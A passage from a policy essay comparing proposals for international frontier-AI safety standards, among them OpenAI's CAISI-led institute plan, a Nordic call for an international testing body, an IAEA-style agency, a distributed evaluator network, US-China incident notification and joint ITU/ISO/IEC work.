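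OpenAI proposed something close to the first group on 21 September 2026, in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*. CAISI would lead, working with national industry bodies and the institutes of ten other countries, including Britain, India, Kenya and Singapore. The standards would focus on AI systems that help develop their successors. They would cover how to measure that automation, when a human must review it, and how to classify and report incidents.

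OpenAI wrote that these standards "would not be licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements for AI models", as Constantin reported in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards* (2026). Each government would decide whether to write them into its own law. Earlier that month, OpenAI had asked Congress for mandatory rules, including evaluation before deployment, according to Stanciuc's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (2026). The two requests are compatible because a national law could make an international test compulsory. If Congress does nothing, only the voluntary standards remain.

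In July OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had suggested a stronger incentive. According to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026), he wanted an American-led forum to give countries and companies access to the technology if they took part and followed the rules. Many governments would probably accept a demanding standard in return for access to the best models, but they would also become more dependent on the country and the companies that could withdraw that access.

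The institutes could write the deep version of the biological and cyber rule, or at least design its test. They can keep dangerous questions confidential, and their staff know from experience how tests go wrong. But they generally test with the developer's permission, and a developer that expects an embarrassing result can refuse. CAISI may also have too few resources. It belongs to the US Commerce Department, so Gadinis's warning about White House control applies to it too.

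### A new international institution

The leaders of Finland and Norway want governments to make testing compulsory. Leaders and ministers from 21 countries, along with the European Commission, had signed their call when the Dutch government published it on 22 September, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). By 13 October it had signatories from more than 30 countries, most of them European, according to Komaitis's *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer* (2026).

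They want developers to test models before launch and give qualified outside experts enough access to assess the risks. They also want UN members to consider creating an international body that would set standards, verify compliance, and convene governments when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds. If it had the necessary powers, such a body could combine a strict rule with international inspection, which neither the ITU nor SC 42 can do.

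The new body's weakness is that its signatories on 22 September did not include the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan or India. Most leading developers would therefore be outside its reach, except when they sold to its members. Those members could refuse models that had not passed its tests, as governments do with foreign airlines, and the EU already has much of the legal power to do so. British prime minister Andy Burnham has said he wants to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming G20 presidency, and both the United States and China belong to the G20.

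Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. It would grow out of the network of safety institutes, starting with joint tests and later trying out inspections of data centres. Only countries whose regulation the agency had certified could import the most advanced AI chips, a rule meant to put pressure on countries that stay out.

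Losing access to chips would hurt a developer far more than losing a certificate. But the plan depends on the United States, which already controls exports of advanced chips and would have to apply those controls on the agency's behalf. It also assumes that frontier models need enormous computing power. Belfield acknowledges that the case would be much weaker if better algorithms let developers build them with less. Belfield also expects institutions like this to take years or decades to build.

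A new institution would also face competition from the World AI Cooperation Organization, which the 29 countries that signed the Shanghai agreement in July are already founding. If European governments backed one body and China another, developers would have one more forum to choose from, and neither body could represent both European governments and China.

### A network on the internet's pattern

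Komaitis supports mandatory testing but doubts that a central institution should organise it. Several organisations, including the IETF and ICANN, each run part of the internet, and none controls all of it. Internet security developed similarly. After the Morris worm, a self-spreading program, disrupted much of the internet in 1988, one emergency response centre opened, followed by many more in different countries and industries. In 1990 the centres created a forum, FIRST, to share what they learned.

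Komaitis wants AI evaluation to grow the same way, with institutes in many countries using comparable methods. An evaluator in Nairobi might notice a problem with a local language or public service that one in Silicon Valley would miss. In an early example, Eswatini's standards authority and AICE Africa, an AI governance organisation, opened a centre in October that plans to set up a laboratory to test AI systems against local conditions, according to allAfrica (2026). Countries with their own evaluators would depend less on developers' claims and be less likely to abstain when SC 42 votes on a test.

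Network operators share news of an attack with the internet's security teams because their own networks could be next, and the teams don't ask anyone to give up a profitable product. AI evaluators may not have that advantage. Even if twenty institutes agreed that a model had failed the biological test, they couldn't stop its release unless one of their governments had a law against it. A network of institutes could therefore greatly improve the evidence without making any rule stricter. It would also need common methods and a way to accredit laboratories, as Komaitis accepts, so somebody would still have to write the standard.

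### Would the United States and China both accept any of these?

| Proposal | Stringency | Technical depth | Enforceability | Acceptance by the United States and China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA-style body with federal oversight | High, if the mandatory stage arrives | Potentially high | High in the American market | The American order stalled; China would very probably refuse |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | As high as its members choose | Potentially high | Low, since companies can stay out | The White House asked companies to act first; no Chinese developer is known to be involved |
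| Safety institutes led by CAISI | Low, with no release threshold | High | Low until a government makes the tests compulsory | The United States might accept; China is not on OpenAI's list |
| New international institution | High, if it gets the powers its supporters want | Depends on whom it can hire | High among its members | Neither had signed by 22 September |
| Distributed network | Low by itself | Uneven, but could improve | Depends on national laws | Possible for both, because it would commit them to little |

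The proposals that China and the United States would find easiest to accept are therefore mostly the ones that would restrict developers least.

China would have a particular problem with Hassabis's mandatory stage. A Chinese developer that wanted to sell a frontier model in the United States would first have to give it to an American body that works with the National Laboratories. Chinese officials would surely see this as letting a rival government inspect their best technology. American officials would react the same way if China demanded early access to an American model.

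In September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed a narrower step, notifying each other of AI incidents that reached the level of a national security risk, according to Curi (2026), in *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways*. Neither country would have to open its models or accept a limit on them, but they would have to agree on which incidents are that serious. OpenAI's proposal includes common severity levels. SC 42 also has a project on reporting AI incidents, and both countries' national bodies vote there.

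Incident reporting is probably where an international standard could win both governments' support soonest. Such a standard would not stop a dangerous release, but records of near misses could give a later committee some of the evidence it needs to set a threshold.

### Could the ITU, ISO and IEC work together?

The three organisations have written video compression standards together since the 1990s. In 2001, experts from ITU-T and MPEG, an ISO/IEC group, formed a joint team that finished a format in 2003. The ITU calls it H.264, and ISO and IEC publish the same design as ISO/IEC 14496-10. The format became one of the most widely used video formats in the world, and joint teams produced successors in 2013 and 2020. More recently, the same organisations worked together on JPEG AI.

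The video teams settled many arguments by compressing the same clips with competing methods and comparing picture quality at the same data rate. A joint AI team could similarly run several test designs on one model and check which gave the most consistent results. But the video engineers could repeat each other's experiments on their own computers, whereas an AI team would need a model without its safeguards and might have to withhold the results from some of its own members.

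Film and television companies also wanted a common format, because a video is useless on a device that can't decode it. Even so, disputes over patent fees for the 2013 standard encouraged Google, Amazon, Netflix and others to develop a competing format, which they released in 2018. Joint work ended competition between the ITU and ISO/IEC, but it didn't stop companies from setting up another forum.

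A joint text on the biological and cyber rule would need approval from both organisations, so its opponents could choose where to fight it:

| Joint text | Enough to block it at an ITU study group meeting | Enough to block it in SC 42, if only its 49 P-members vote |
|---|---|---|
| Full rule with a release threshold | One government | 13 national bodies |
| Test method only, as a technical text | Two governments, or one that declares policy implications and then opposes it | 13 national bodies |

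Working together would therefore make a strict rule harder to pass than in SC 42 alone. Collaboration makes more sense for the test method. A joint text could reach telecom regulators through the ITU and European standards committees through ISO and IEC, and developers could not exploit differences between two official tests.

The three organisations have so far cooperated more loosely on AI. They held an AI standards summit in Seoul in December 2025, and they share the database launched earlier that year. A committee can use the database to see whether another is already writing the same test, but neither the summit nor the database can make the two merge their work.

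### Taking a smaller group's text to ISO and IEC

A small group could instead write the test, try it out and then bring it to ISO and IEC. This has worked for the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. One of its projects developed a format for listing the components of a piece of software, and ISO and IEC adopted it as ISO/IEC 5962 in 2021.

The Linux Foundation now hosts the Appia Foundation, which OpenAI helped to found. Appia plans to turn international standards into detailed criteria that outside assessors can use, according to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*. Experts told Roberts and Ziosi in 2025 that OpenAI was largely absent from standards work, but it now also takes part in SC 42, so the shortage of frontier developers there may be easing.

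The Standards Authority, the safety institutes and the American project that ANSI announced in June could all supply a first text. Adoption by ISO/IEC would give that text the standing in trade law that a private document usually lacks. But adoption takes about five months, and Hassabis suggested updating the tests every three months. If the text included the test tasks themselves, at least one update would probably be due before it was published.

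The group would do better to submit the parts that change slowly. OpenAI has listed what it thinks an assessment should disclose: which system the testers examined, what tools it had, how they drew out its abilities, what resources they used, and how they checked the results. A standard could require these disclosures for any model, which would make a poor test easier to spot, though it would not define what score is too high.

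National bodies would still have to approve the text, and those outside the group might resent having no part in writing it. A group of American companies would be in much the same position as the NSA with its ciphers. Institutes from several countries would have a better chance, especially if they could show that they had run the test separately and got similar results.

### Splitting the rule between several bodies

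Several bodies could share the work of making the biological and cyber rule. Safety institutes could write the tasks, keep them secret and replace them when models score too close to the maximum for the tasks to be useful. SC 42 could standardise how to design a test and report its results, perhaps jointly with the ITU. Governments could then set the limit in their own laws, with inspectors who have access to the models and penalties large enough to deter violations. The ITU could help countries without an institute to use the results.

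Under this arrangement, the United States and China could use the same test method without accepting the same limit, and national bodies would not have to vote again each time the tasks changed. But developers could release models first in the country with the highest limit, and people elsewhere could download any whose weights were public. The institutes would also have a lot of hidden influence through their choice of tasks.

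The institutes could begin without waiting for SC 42 or a treaty. Two of them could run the same biological test on the same model, with the developer's permission, and publish the difference between their scores. If the difference were large, it would be too early for any body to base a legal limit on that test.
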